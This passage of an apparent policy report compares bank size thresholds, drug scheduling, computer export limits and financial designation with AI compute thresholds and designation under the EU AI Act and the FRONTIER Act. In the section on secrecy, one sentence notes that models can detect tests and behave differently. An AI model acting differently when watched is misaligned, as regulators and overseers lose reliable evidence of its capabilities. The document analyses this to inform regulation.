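Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found bunching at the legal thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion but none at $20 billion or $40 billion, which suggests that banks are responding to the law rather than favouring round numbers. Bunching also shifted when the thresholds changed. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), bunching at $50 billion then eased, and banks began to bunch below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022)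 reports a similar effect at an older threshold of $250 million, set under a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. It found significant bunching there from 1996 to 2004 and none in the years before the threshold existed.

Alvero and colleagues used the size of the clusters to estimate what the rules cost. They look for the bank that is indifferent between shrinking and complying. If x is the natural logarithm of that bank's preferred size divided by the threshold, then:

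cost of the rules as a share of profit ≈ 1 − (1 + x) × e^(−x)

With a $10 billion threshold, this bank would have had about $11 billion in assets without the rules. That makes x about 0.095, so giving up 9% of its assets costs the bank only about 0.4% of its annual profit. The loss is small because, in the model, the bank has to pay more and more to attract each extra deposit, so the last billion dollars earns it very little. A bank that would have $20 billion without the rules loses far more by shrinking to $10 billion, so it complies with the rules instead.

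Most of the avoidance was also temporary. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion, then crossed it by buying other banks. Of 93 banks that reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks earned a lower return on their assets while they waited, and the banks they then bought were larger and riskier than usual. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold also charged higher rates on commercial loans.

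Compute thresholds probably have a similar effect. A developer planning a run of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP can get below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ by cutting the run by 8%, which loses very little capability, but one planning a run of 10²⁶ would have to cut it by nine-tenths. If cutting the run were the only way to avoid the threshold, the law would mostly miss models that would barely have crossed it, and a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is hardly more worrying than the many others below the threshold.

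Lawmakers can also reduce bunching by adding duties in smaller steps. The Cleveland Fed thinks bunching is weaker at $250 billion because that threshold mostly tightens existing requirements, while the $100 billion threshold introduces new ones. Lawmakers can prevent companies from splitting up to avoid a threshold, too. Ballew and colleagues point out that a banking group can't escape the $10 billion threshold by dividing its assets among subsidiaries, because the rules count the whole group. The FRONTIER Act likewise adds up revenue and spending across affiliated companies.

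### Shrinking for the day of the measurement

The largest international banks have found it cheaper to shrink only while regulators are measuring. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores these banks each year to identify global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The score is a weighted average of a bank's share of 12 kinds of activity, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with at least 130 points goes on the list and must hold more capital, and the requirement rises with roughly every further 100 points. Ten of the 12 measurements, which make up about 87% of the score, are taken on the last day of the bank's financial year.

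*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) estimates quarterly systemic importance scores for large EU banks from 2014 to 2020. Banks on the list of systemically important banks reduced their scores at year-end by nearly 20 points on average, and some by more than 70. Without these reductions, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list, and the other ten would have moved to a higher capital requirement.

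Banks can have other reasons to shrink in December, such as taxes and contributions to deposit insurance. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* that there is no clear case of systematic manipulation in US data from 2018 to 2023. But Garcia and colleagues found larger reductions at listed banks under more pressure from capital requirements. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) also found stronger effects at banks with more to gain. Taxes alone would not obviously produce that pattern, and the scores are misleading whatever the motive.

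The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called it "unacceptable" for banks to shrink temporarily before the year-end measurement. Its main proposal is to average frequent measurements taken throughout the year. If a bank scored 150 all year except for the last ten days, when it shrank to 125, averaging its four quarter-end scores would give about 144, while averaging its daily scores would give about 149.

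| How regulators measure | Calculation | Score | On the list (130 or more)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the year | 125 | 125 | No |
| Average of four quarter-ends | (150 + 150 + 150 + 125) ÷ 4 | 143.75 | Yes |
| Average of every day | (355 × 150 + 10 × 125) ÷ 365 | 149.3 | Yes |

The bank can still avoid the trigger under a quarterly average by shrinking for ten days at the end of every quarter, which would bring the average back to 125. Under a daily average, the same 25-point reduction would have to last more than 292 days, so the bank really would be smaller for most of the year.

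Averaging requires more reporting, and the Basel Committee asked whether to apply it to every bank in the exercise or only some. In November 2024, the Committee said the work would continue in 2025. In the United States, a Federal Reserve proposal from March 2026 would use averages for some measurements that now come from a single date. It would also narrow the steps in the capital surcharge from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), so dropping one step would reduce a bank's surcharge by only a fifth as much as it does now.

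Developers can't manipulate training compute this way, because operations already performed still count on the reporting date. But a trigger based on monthly users or annual revenue has the same weakness as the bank scores. The FRONTIER Act uses totals over 36 months, which makes manipulating the timing harder.

### Gaps in what a compute threshold counts

The argument that developers must give up capability to stay below a compute threshold fails if they can get the same capability with less of the compute that the law counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four common techniques that can have this effect. Developers use all of them for ordinary engineering reasons, so a model can end up below the threshold even if no one meant to avoid the law. Pistillo and Villalobos treat the techniques as problems with how the law is drafted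 and propose a correction for each.

| Technique | Problem in the legal text | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a trained model | President Biden's order did not say whether this compute counts | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Training a new model with help from an older one, for example by distillation | Neither that order nor the AI Act says whether to count the older model's contribution when the older model is below the threshold | Allow for a compute saving of up to about 10 times |
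| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | Both the original and the result can be below the threshold | Allow for a saving of 20–76% |
| Using more compute to answer each question | Neither law counts it | Take this compute into account |

Lawmakers have since dealt with part of this. The order is no longer in force, and both the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning. The last gap is still open, and it may be the largest. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually make up for training a model with about 99% less compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The cost of each answer would limit how many people could use the model this way, but a few expensive answers might be enough for someone planning an attack. Lawmakers can't easily count this compute toward a threshold that applies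 before release, because users decide later how much to use.

The other corrections would complicate the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using an older model as a teacher. If the regulator assumes that the teacher reduced the compute needed by a factor of three, the adjusted total is 6 × 10²⁴ and the model stays below the EU threshold. With a factor of ten, the total is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold. Someone has to choose the factor, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the available estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A law could fix a single factor in advance, which would keep the threshold clear but overstate the compute of some models and understate that of others.

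Better definitions also don't help if a developer reports the wrong number. Cloud companies' records offer only a partial check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, because each company sees only its own customers and the records don't cover a developer's own data centres. Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

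### When a modified model gets a new provider

Much of the extra training happens at companies that did not build the original model. The Commission usually treats such a company as a provider if its extra training used more than a third of the original training compute, but this test is only a presumption, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Under the July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says it will assess changes case by case.

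The one-third test spares companies that adapt a model to their own documents or products. DLA Piper notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. But if the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could add 1.5 × 10²⁵ and stay below one-third, even though training a model from scratch with that much compute would create a presumption of systemic risk. The original developer would still have duties for its own model, but it may know nothing about the other company's changes.

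DLA Piper's lawyers have seen fine-tuning quickly change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute, and they think such a change could count as significant. A company that stays below the one-third threshold therefore can't be sure that it has no duties. It may not even be able to calculate the threshold, since many developers don't publish their training compute.

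The guidelines are stricter about compressed and distilled versions. If the original model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, its training compute is included in the count for the smaller version, so a developer can't escape the rules for general-purpose models just by releasing a smaller copy. This covers part of the second gap that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, but they are mainly concerned with models distilled from a teacher that was itself below a threshold.

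### Avoiding a designation

Researchers can measure bunching just below a threshold only if they know where the threshold is. When officials decide case by case, there is no fixed threshold, so the evidence of avoidance comes mostly from individual cases. The lack of statistical evidence doesn't mean that companies avoid designation less often than they avoid fixed thresholds.

A company can restructure until the reasons for its designation no longer apply. Meta removed business users from Marketplace, and GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, sold much of its business before US regulators lifted its designation. The law has succeeded if the company has given up the activity that caused concern, but merely moving that activity elsewhere is avoidance. For example, an AI developer could transfer a model to an affiliate, which would change who answers to the regulator but not what the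 model can do.

Companies can also work around the designation of a specific product. A developer could retire a designated model and release a slightly different one, much as chemists design new drugs to fall outside a list of banned substances. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders guard against this because they normally cover modified versions.

Companies can lobby under either system. In June 2026, banking associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise its asset thresholds to account for growth and inflation since 2019, and to index them automatically in future (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Outsiders can see a request like that and argue against it, and a higher threshold would apply to every bank. If a company instead persuades officials not to designate it, there may be no public record of the lobbying.

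Officials who judge individual cases also depend more on what companies tell them. A developer could share only its reassuring test results, or offer an older version of its model for testing. Alvero and colleagues provide some evidence that companies slant information in their own favour. They found that the compliance costs banks estimated in surveys were usually much higher than those implied by the banks' behaviour. Officials can limit the problem by choosing the tests themselves, demanding internal records and reopening decisions based on misleading information, as the EU can under the Digital Markets Act.

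### How much secrecy helps

If officials keep their criteria secret, a developer can't aim for a result just below the threshold. How much this helps depends on how easily a developer could lower the measurement. For training compute, the banking evidence suggests that secrecy would mainly catch companies that were already close to the threshold, but it would leave every developer that might be covered unable to plan. That harm outweighs the benefit, especially since a regulator can designate the few companies just below a public threshold that concern it. Garcia and colleagues similarly recommend combining the bank scores with supervisors' judgement.

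Secrecy is more justified for capability tests, which developers can game more easily. But officials' decisions can reveal secret criteria. Suppose officials designate any model above a secret score on a scale of 100, and a developer can estimate its own models' scores accurately. Each decision shows whether the cutoff is above or below that model's score. In the best case for the developer, each decision would halve the possible range, and five would narrow it to about three points. A large company that submits many models could learn roughly where the cutoff is over time, while a new competitor would not know. Officials would therefore lose little by publishing the cutoff, as long as they keep the test questions secret and change them regularly.

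Even when the test questions are new, models can increasingly detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. This weakens any trigger based on measured capabilities.

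## Keeping up with change in drug schedules and computer export limits

A trigger can also stop working without anybody trying to avoid it, because the law doesn't keep up with changes in technology. American officials have long tried to keep drug law and export law current, but they fell behind in both. Drug law mostly designates substances one at a time, while chemists keep inventing new ones. Export law in the 1990s relied on a numerical limit on computer speed, although computers were getting faster every year.

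### How a substance gets onto a schedule

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and people can legally handle them only in approved research. Drugs in Schedules II to V have medical uses and progressively lower risks, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain, is in Schedule II, while cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V.

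The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides where a substance goes, but it must first ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do most of that work. The Act lists eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. evidence of its pharmacological effect
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
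4. how people have abused it in the past and how they do so now
5. how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how far it causes dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance

The Act gives the factors no weights, and the FDA has never written down what "potential for abuse" means, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The blog post *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) summarises the audit. The DEA acted on 208 substances between 2020 and 2025, and 95 of them required an evaluation by the health department. Of those 95 cases, 84 had reached a final decision, and the DEA followed the department's recommendation in all of them. The DEA's review therefore took time and changed none of the outcomes,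 although the prospect of it may have made the department's evaluators more careful.

The process can take years. The FDA took three years to evaluate xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs, and by spring 2026 the DEA still had not finished its own review. FDA officials told GAO that the missing definition is a problem for substances like xylazine, which don't closely resemble anything already on the schedules.

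Congress has sped up scheduling for new medicines. When the FDA approves a medicine that needs controls, the manufacturer can't sell it until the DEA has scheduled it. The average wait grew from about 50 days in the late 1990s to nearly 240 days in 2009–2013, and in 2015 Congress gave the DEA a deadline of 90 days. A deadline is realistic for these medicines because the manufacturer has already run clinical trials, whereas new street drugs appear before anyone has run trials on them.

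### Emergency orders and the analogue law

In 1984 Congress allowed the DEA to put a substance in Schedule I temporarily when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency must consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. It must give 30 days' notice. An order now lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by a year while it works on a permanent decision.

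The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a stimulant called "Euphoria" while it was under a temporary order. They argued that Congress could not let an official decide what counts as a crime. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the "imminent hazard" test, the three factors and the notice requirement limited the official's discretion enough. The statute bars direct court challenges to a temporary order, but a defendant can still challenge the order at trial. Officials can therefore act quickly, even where violations can lead to prison, if the legislature first limits their discretion.

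The analogue law of 1986 is faster still, since nobody has to list the substance. A drug meant for human consumption counts as a Schedule I substance if it is substantially similar to one in Schedule I or II. Most courts require both a similar chemical structure and a similar real or claimed effect. This is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it has the drawbacks he describes, since experts can argue about "substantially similar" again in every trial. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA considers the analogue law less effective in practice than scheduling a specific substance.

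The law also makes it hard to know in advance what is illegal. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", a group of synthetic stimulants, to a video store in Virginia. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the substance and the features that made it an analogue. The trial judge had told the jury it could convict on less, so the Court sent the case back to the lower court.

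An AI law could borrow this idea by covering any model similar to a designated one, much as Transformer suggested for models whose capabilities are like those of models above a compute threshold. The law would then apply to a new model from its first day. But developers would face the same uncertainty as sellers of new stimulants, and "similar" is probably harder to define for models than for molecules.

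### From single molecules to a whole class

Sellers quickly replaced banned substances with new ones. In March 2011 the DEA temporarily banned five synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of marijuana. As others took their place, Congress banned more in July 2012, including whole chemical families. Ten months later the DEA had to temporarily ban three more that fell outside those families. Europe had the same problem, and the EU's drug agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014, about two a week.

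Fentanyl was more urgent because tiny amounts can kill. In February 2018 the DEA stopped scheduling variants one at a time and temporarily put a whole class, "fentanyl-related substances", into Schedule I. The class covers molecules that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of change, such as swapping one chemical group for another. A chemist can check a new molecule against that list without asking the DEA. Because new variants were appearing so quickly, the agency had replaced designation with something close to a bright-line rule.

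Making the rule permanent took more than seven years. The FDA estimated that the class could include up to 24 million chemicals, depending on how one counts, and the normal process requires a separate evaluation for each. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026) reports that the DEA asked for evaluations in April 2019 and that the health department began sending them in July 2020, after the order's original two years had run out. Congress repeatedly extended the order, then in July 2025 put the class into Schedule I by statute, which requires no scientific evaluation.

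The order seems to have discouraged new variants. GAO reported in 2021 that law-enforcement encounters with the newly covered substances had fallen by about 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. Some of the fall may have other causes, since China adopted a similar class-wide ban in May 2019 and traffickers could already get plenty of ordinary fentanyl. American deaths involving synthetic opioids still rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to over 70,000 in 2021, and most were from fentanyl itself, which had been scheduled all along.

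The class may also include inactive substances, and it leaves out dangerous opioids that are not chemically related to fentanyl, such as the nitazenes, which began to appear in the United States around 2019. Some bills would have created a quick way to remove substances that turned out to be harmless, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the 2025 Act does not. Such a substance stays in Schedule I until it goes through the usual slow process or Congress acts. Showing that a substance is harmless takes research, and researchers need special registration to study Schedule I drugs, although the Act simplified that registration.

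### Kratom and marijuana

An emergency order can also move too fast. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would put the two main active chemicals in kratom into Schedule I, possibly within a month. Kratom is a Southeast Asian leaf that many Americans took for pain or to get off opioids. Under the emergency procedure, the agency had to consider comments from the health department but not from the public. Users protested, more than 100,000 people signed a petition, and members of Congress from both parties objected. In October the DEA withdrew the plan, invited public comments and asked the FDA for a full evaluation.

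Kratom is still not a controlled substance under federal law, but the DEA has taken a narrower approach. In July 2026 it announced that it would temporarily control products containing more than a certain concentration of 7-hydroxymitragynine, a chemical in kratom, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*. In August it issued an emergency order on three synthetic relatives of that chemical, Drug Discovery and Development reported. One of the synthetics under discussion, MGM-16, was not yet on the market, so officials can sometimes act before a new drug is sold.

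It is hard to tell whether the 2016 withdrawal was a mistake. It kept a popular product legal while the evidence was thin, but also left the stronger derivatives federally unscheduled for a decade. The emergency procedure included no good way to find out what users and outside scientists knew, and the agency learned it through a political fight.

Marijuana has the opposite problem. Congress put it in Schedule I in 1970, and a petition to move it to a less restrictive schedule was filed in 1972. The DEA's administrative judge recommended looser control in 1988, but the head of the agency refused. A court upheld that refusal in 1994, 22 years after the petition was filed.

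The current attempt to reschedule marijuana began in October 2022, when President Biden asked for a review. The health department recommended Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed that change in May 2024. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) describes how officials had changed their test for "accepted medical use", a term the Act doesn't define and the DEA had long read strictly. The plant had not become safer, but under the new test, wide clinical experience could be enough without rigorous trials. Mikos (2024) notes that more than 30,000 practitioners in 38 states had already recommended the drug to patients.

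The proposal then stalled until President Trump ordered the Justice Department to finish it in December 2025. In April 2026 the department moved marijuana in FDA-approved medicines and marijuana under state medical licences to Schedule III, and left the rest in Schedule I. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) reports that opponents challenged the April order in court while a DEA judge prepared to hear the case for moving the rest.

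That hearing began on 29 June. Three months later the judge paused it to consider whether to admit the GAO audit of drug scheduling, although the audit makes no finding about cannabis (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). In October he refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed new briefs (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs, but the judge had not yet made his recommendation. Later that month cannabis companies sued the DEA over the requirements that came with rescheduling. Four years after Biden's request, officials had still not settled the status of most marijuana.

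The agencies had agreed in all 84 cases without written procedures, but the lack of procedures gave opponents an argument in the one case that many people cared about.

### Computer export limits, 1996 to 2006

Export officials used a simpler measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They required a licence to send fast computers to certain countries, for fear that foreign governments would use them to design weapons. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 audit, explained that a higher MTOPS figure meant a faster machine in principle, but not necessarily a faster one at any given task.

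In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. It had two limits, a lower one for military buyers and a higher one for civilian buyers (Johnson 2000, testimony for GAO). The table shows the civilian limit.

| Announced | Limit for Tier 3 civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Increase | Months since the last change |
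|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times | 12 |

The export limit did not change for three and a half years. If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, they rose about fivefold in that time, but the first increase less than doubled the limit. The government then had to raise it four more times in 30 months. In August 2000 it also merged the military and civilian limits. By 2002 the limit was 27 times its 1996 level.

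Congress caused some of the delay. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before sending a computer above a certain speed to a Tier 3 country, and the president could raise that level only after a waiting period. The level he proposed in August 2000 took effect on 28 February 2001, 180 days after his report reached Congress, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*. By then he had already announced the next increase. In 1999, Apple's new Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was above the notification level. Apple ran advertisements boasting that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon.

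International agreement added another delay. About forty countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed on a higher computer limit in December 2002. The United States adopted that limit in its own rules a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

Raising the threshold on time would not have fixed everything. It applied to each machine separately, which had made sense when computing jobs ran on a single machine, but buyers could link many slower machines into a cluster. GAO concluded in December 2000 that clustering had made the controls ineffective at keeping powerful computing from the countries they targeted. It also called MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure.

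Nobody showed, either, that the computers below each new limit were harmless. The 1996 change rested on a Stanford study that didn't assess how foreign militaries could use the machines, according to GAO. Export licences then fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to do much of the screening themselves. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the last increase in the table and found the official justification inadequate. IT World Canada reported GAO's complaint that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations. The government argued that such machines would soon be so common that it could not control them. This may well have been true, but wide availability doesn't make a computer any less able to simulate a nuclear explosion.

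In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to processors built for scientific work. Even with this better measure, officials have had to raise the limit from 0.75 weighted teraflops to 70.

The same thing happened with AI chips. In October 2022 the department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia offered the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections but the same processing power. A year later the department dropped connection speed as a criterion, so the restrictions covered the A800 too. That was quick for a regulator, but Chinese companies could buy the chips in the meantime.

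### How far AI moves while officials decide

These delays would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, as in the earlier FRONTIER Act example. The table shows how much compute a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need after each delay.

| Delay | Where it occurred | Compute needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Planned emergency order on kratom | 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
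| 6 months | Typical gap between computer limits in 1999–2001 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 years | FDA evaluation of xylazine | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3.5 years | Computer limit left at 7,000 MTOPS | 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7.4 years | Permanent control of the fentanyl class | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

A threshold of 10²⁶ would be only slightly out of date after a month, but after three and a half years a developer could reach the same capability while staying below the EU's lower threshold. Reviewing the threshold every two years, as the FRONTIER Act does, would be rather slow even if the official could lower the number.

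Fully evaluating each model the way drugs are evaluated for scheduling would be too slow. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so people would be downloading equivalents long before a three-year review ended. Of the methods used for drugs and computer exports, only emergency designation is fast enough for a model that surprises officials. It needs an expiry date, since officials will be acting on thin evidence, and a procedure for hearing from outsiders before a protest forces officials to create one. But as the fentanyl order shows, the legislature may keep extending a temporary designation if nobody finishes the permanent decision.

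The comparison with drugs is too pessimistic in some ways. Regulators of frontier AI deal with a few large companies that have lawyers and want to stay in business, while the DEA chased anonymous chemists. Putting a drug in Schedule I exposes people to prison, which is a good reason for slow procedures. Requirements for extra testing and incident reports are much milder, so officials could impose them sooner and on weaker evidence. People who modify open-weight models most resemble the illicit chemists.

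AI has no good equivalent of the fentanyl class, because no formula identifies which models share a dangerous model's abilities. A laboratory can identify a molecule from a sample, and the molecule's structure gives at least a hint about its effects. The closest equivalent for AI is ancestry, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders use to cover a restricted model's descendants. But a class defined by ancestry would not include a rival's model that had the same abilities and no shared ancestry, much as the fentanyl class did not include the nitazenes.

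Computers and molecules also stay the same after officials have classified them. A machine rated at 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 had the same rating in 2002, and fentanyl has the same structure everywhere. But a developer can change a deployed AI model overnight by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it reason for longer. The developer can also make the model safer, or withdraw it from everyone who uses it through the developer's servers, whereas no exporter could withdraw a computer already in another country. Officials who designate a model therefore have to decide how much it can change before they must review it again.

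## Financial regulation and political pressure on numbers and officials

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the export officials who listened to the computer industry were taking good advice or giving in to lobbying. Political pressure is easier to see in American financial regulation because one law used both a fixed threshold and official designation. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically put stricter Federal Reserve rules on every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. For other financial firms, such as insurers, Congress set no threshold. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators that can designate a firm for Federal Reserve supervision.

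Both triggers have since weakened. Congress raised the main bank threshold to $250 billion in 2018, and by the end of that year FSOC had no designated firms left.

### Capture and ordinary politics

Regulatory capture occurs when those being regulated steer the regulator's decisions. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can offer both in return for favourable rules. The public may lose more than the industry gains, but each person loses so little that hardly anyone organises to resist.

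Suppose a rule costs each of 20 banks $50 million a year, or $1 billion in total, and saves each of 130 million households $10, or $1.3 billion. The rule is worth having, but a bank could profitably spend millions of dollars to get rid of it, while no household would gain by spending even an afternoon defending it.

Stigler thought political pressure could shape fixed rules as well as the decisions of officials with discretion. One of his tests used the fixed weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads. So did states where railways carried freight over longer distances and therefore competed less with trucks.

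Political control differs from capture because an elected government can appoint new regulators or change the law, and voters can object at the next election. Industry may like the result without having caused it. To tell the two apart, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The first part is usually the hardest to show because people disagree about how much financial risk the public should accept, whereas lobbying often leaves evidence.

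### How FSOC designates a firm

FSOC can designate a firm if serious financial distress at the firm, or its activities, including their size, concentration or connections to other firms, "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, who is the Treasury secretary (Federal Register, 2026). That is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. A president who opposes designations can therefore stop them by choosing a Treasury secretary who also opposes them.

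Under its first guidance, from 2012, FSOC reviewed firms in three stages. A firm advanced to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other numerical thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. Staff then studied the firm using existing data, and in the third stage they asked it for information. FSOC dropped the numerical stage in 2019, so firms can no longer use those thresholds to check whether they are likely to face a review.

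FSOC designated four firms, all under the 2012 guidance.

| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG (insurer) | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote, after AIG had sold businesses and reduced its debt |
| GE Capital (lender) | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after GE Capital had more than halved its assets |
| Prudential (insurer) | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote, based largely on a new analysis of the risk |
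| MetLife (insurer) | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling; the government dropped its appeal in 2018 |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can change a firm's behaviour. In April 2015 its parent, General Electric, announced that it would sell most of the business and work with regulators to end the designation. By the time FSOC voted to end it, GE Capital also relied much less on short-term borrowing, which can become unavailable in a crisis. Designation was not General Electric's only reason to sell, since investors valued its factories more highly than its loans. Some of the lending went to Wells Fargo, which was already under strict supervision, but some went to a Canadian pension fund outside those rules.

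FSOC removed the same label from Prudential in 2018, when the company had more assets than when it was designated. By then President Trump's appointees held most of FSOC's seats, and critics saw the decision as political. It is less clear that politics explains AIG's release. FSOC approved that six to three, and Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had chosen to lead the Federal Reserve, voted with the majority.

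Firms can also apply pressure before a designation. When FSOC looked at large asset managers in 2013 and 2014, they lobbied hard against being designated. In July 2014, under President Obama, FSOC told its staff to study the industry's products and activities instead of individual firms. The managers had a reasonable argument, because losses on their funds fall mainly on the investors, so the decision could reflect either successful lobbying or a sensible change of mind.

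### A designation power that nobody uses

FSOC has designated no firm since MetLife. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that the committee had not met because no firm had been selected for designation. Other committees kept watching for risks, and member agencies told the auditors that this was enough. The auditors suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a firm was under in-depth review.

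President Biden was in office for most of that period, so Republican opposition to designation can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps no firm met the standard, or perhaps officials wanted to avoid another lawsuit like MetLife's. Outsiders can't tell, because FSOC doesn't publish a list of firms it could have designated and didn't. With a numerical threshold, anyone can check whether regulators are supervising a bank above it.

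### Guidance that changes with the president

The law on designation has stayed the same, but FSOC has repeatedly rewritten its guidance on how it will use the power. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out that these revisions have followed changes of administration.

| Guidance | President | Tries to deal with risky activities before designating firms? | Requires a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely the firm is to get into distress? | What counts as a threat |
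|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | No | No | Significant damage to the wider economy |
| 2019 | Trump | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |
| 2023 | Biden | No | No | Substantial harm to the financial system's ability to support the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Trump | Yes | Yes | Severe damage to the wider economy |

Under the activities-first approach, FSOC would look for risky practices across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a firm only if that failed. This treats competitors more equally, since a rule about a practice can apply to every firm that engages in it. But if no regulator has authority over the practice, or the one that does is reluctant to act, FSOC loses time finding out. In its Federal Register notice, FSOC acknowledges that the activities-first approach and the cost-benefit analysis could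 delay action on a threat that designation would handle better. It also expects much of its early work with regulators to be "informal and nonpublic", which would make industry influence harder to detect.

The proposal adds an off-ramp. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and it would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. A firm like GE Capital could then get smaller or change its funding without being designated. That could achieve the purpose of designation at lower cost, but six months is a long time for a firm already in trouble. FSOC would keep its separate power to act in an emergency.

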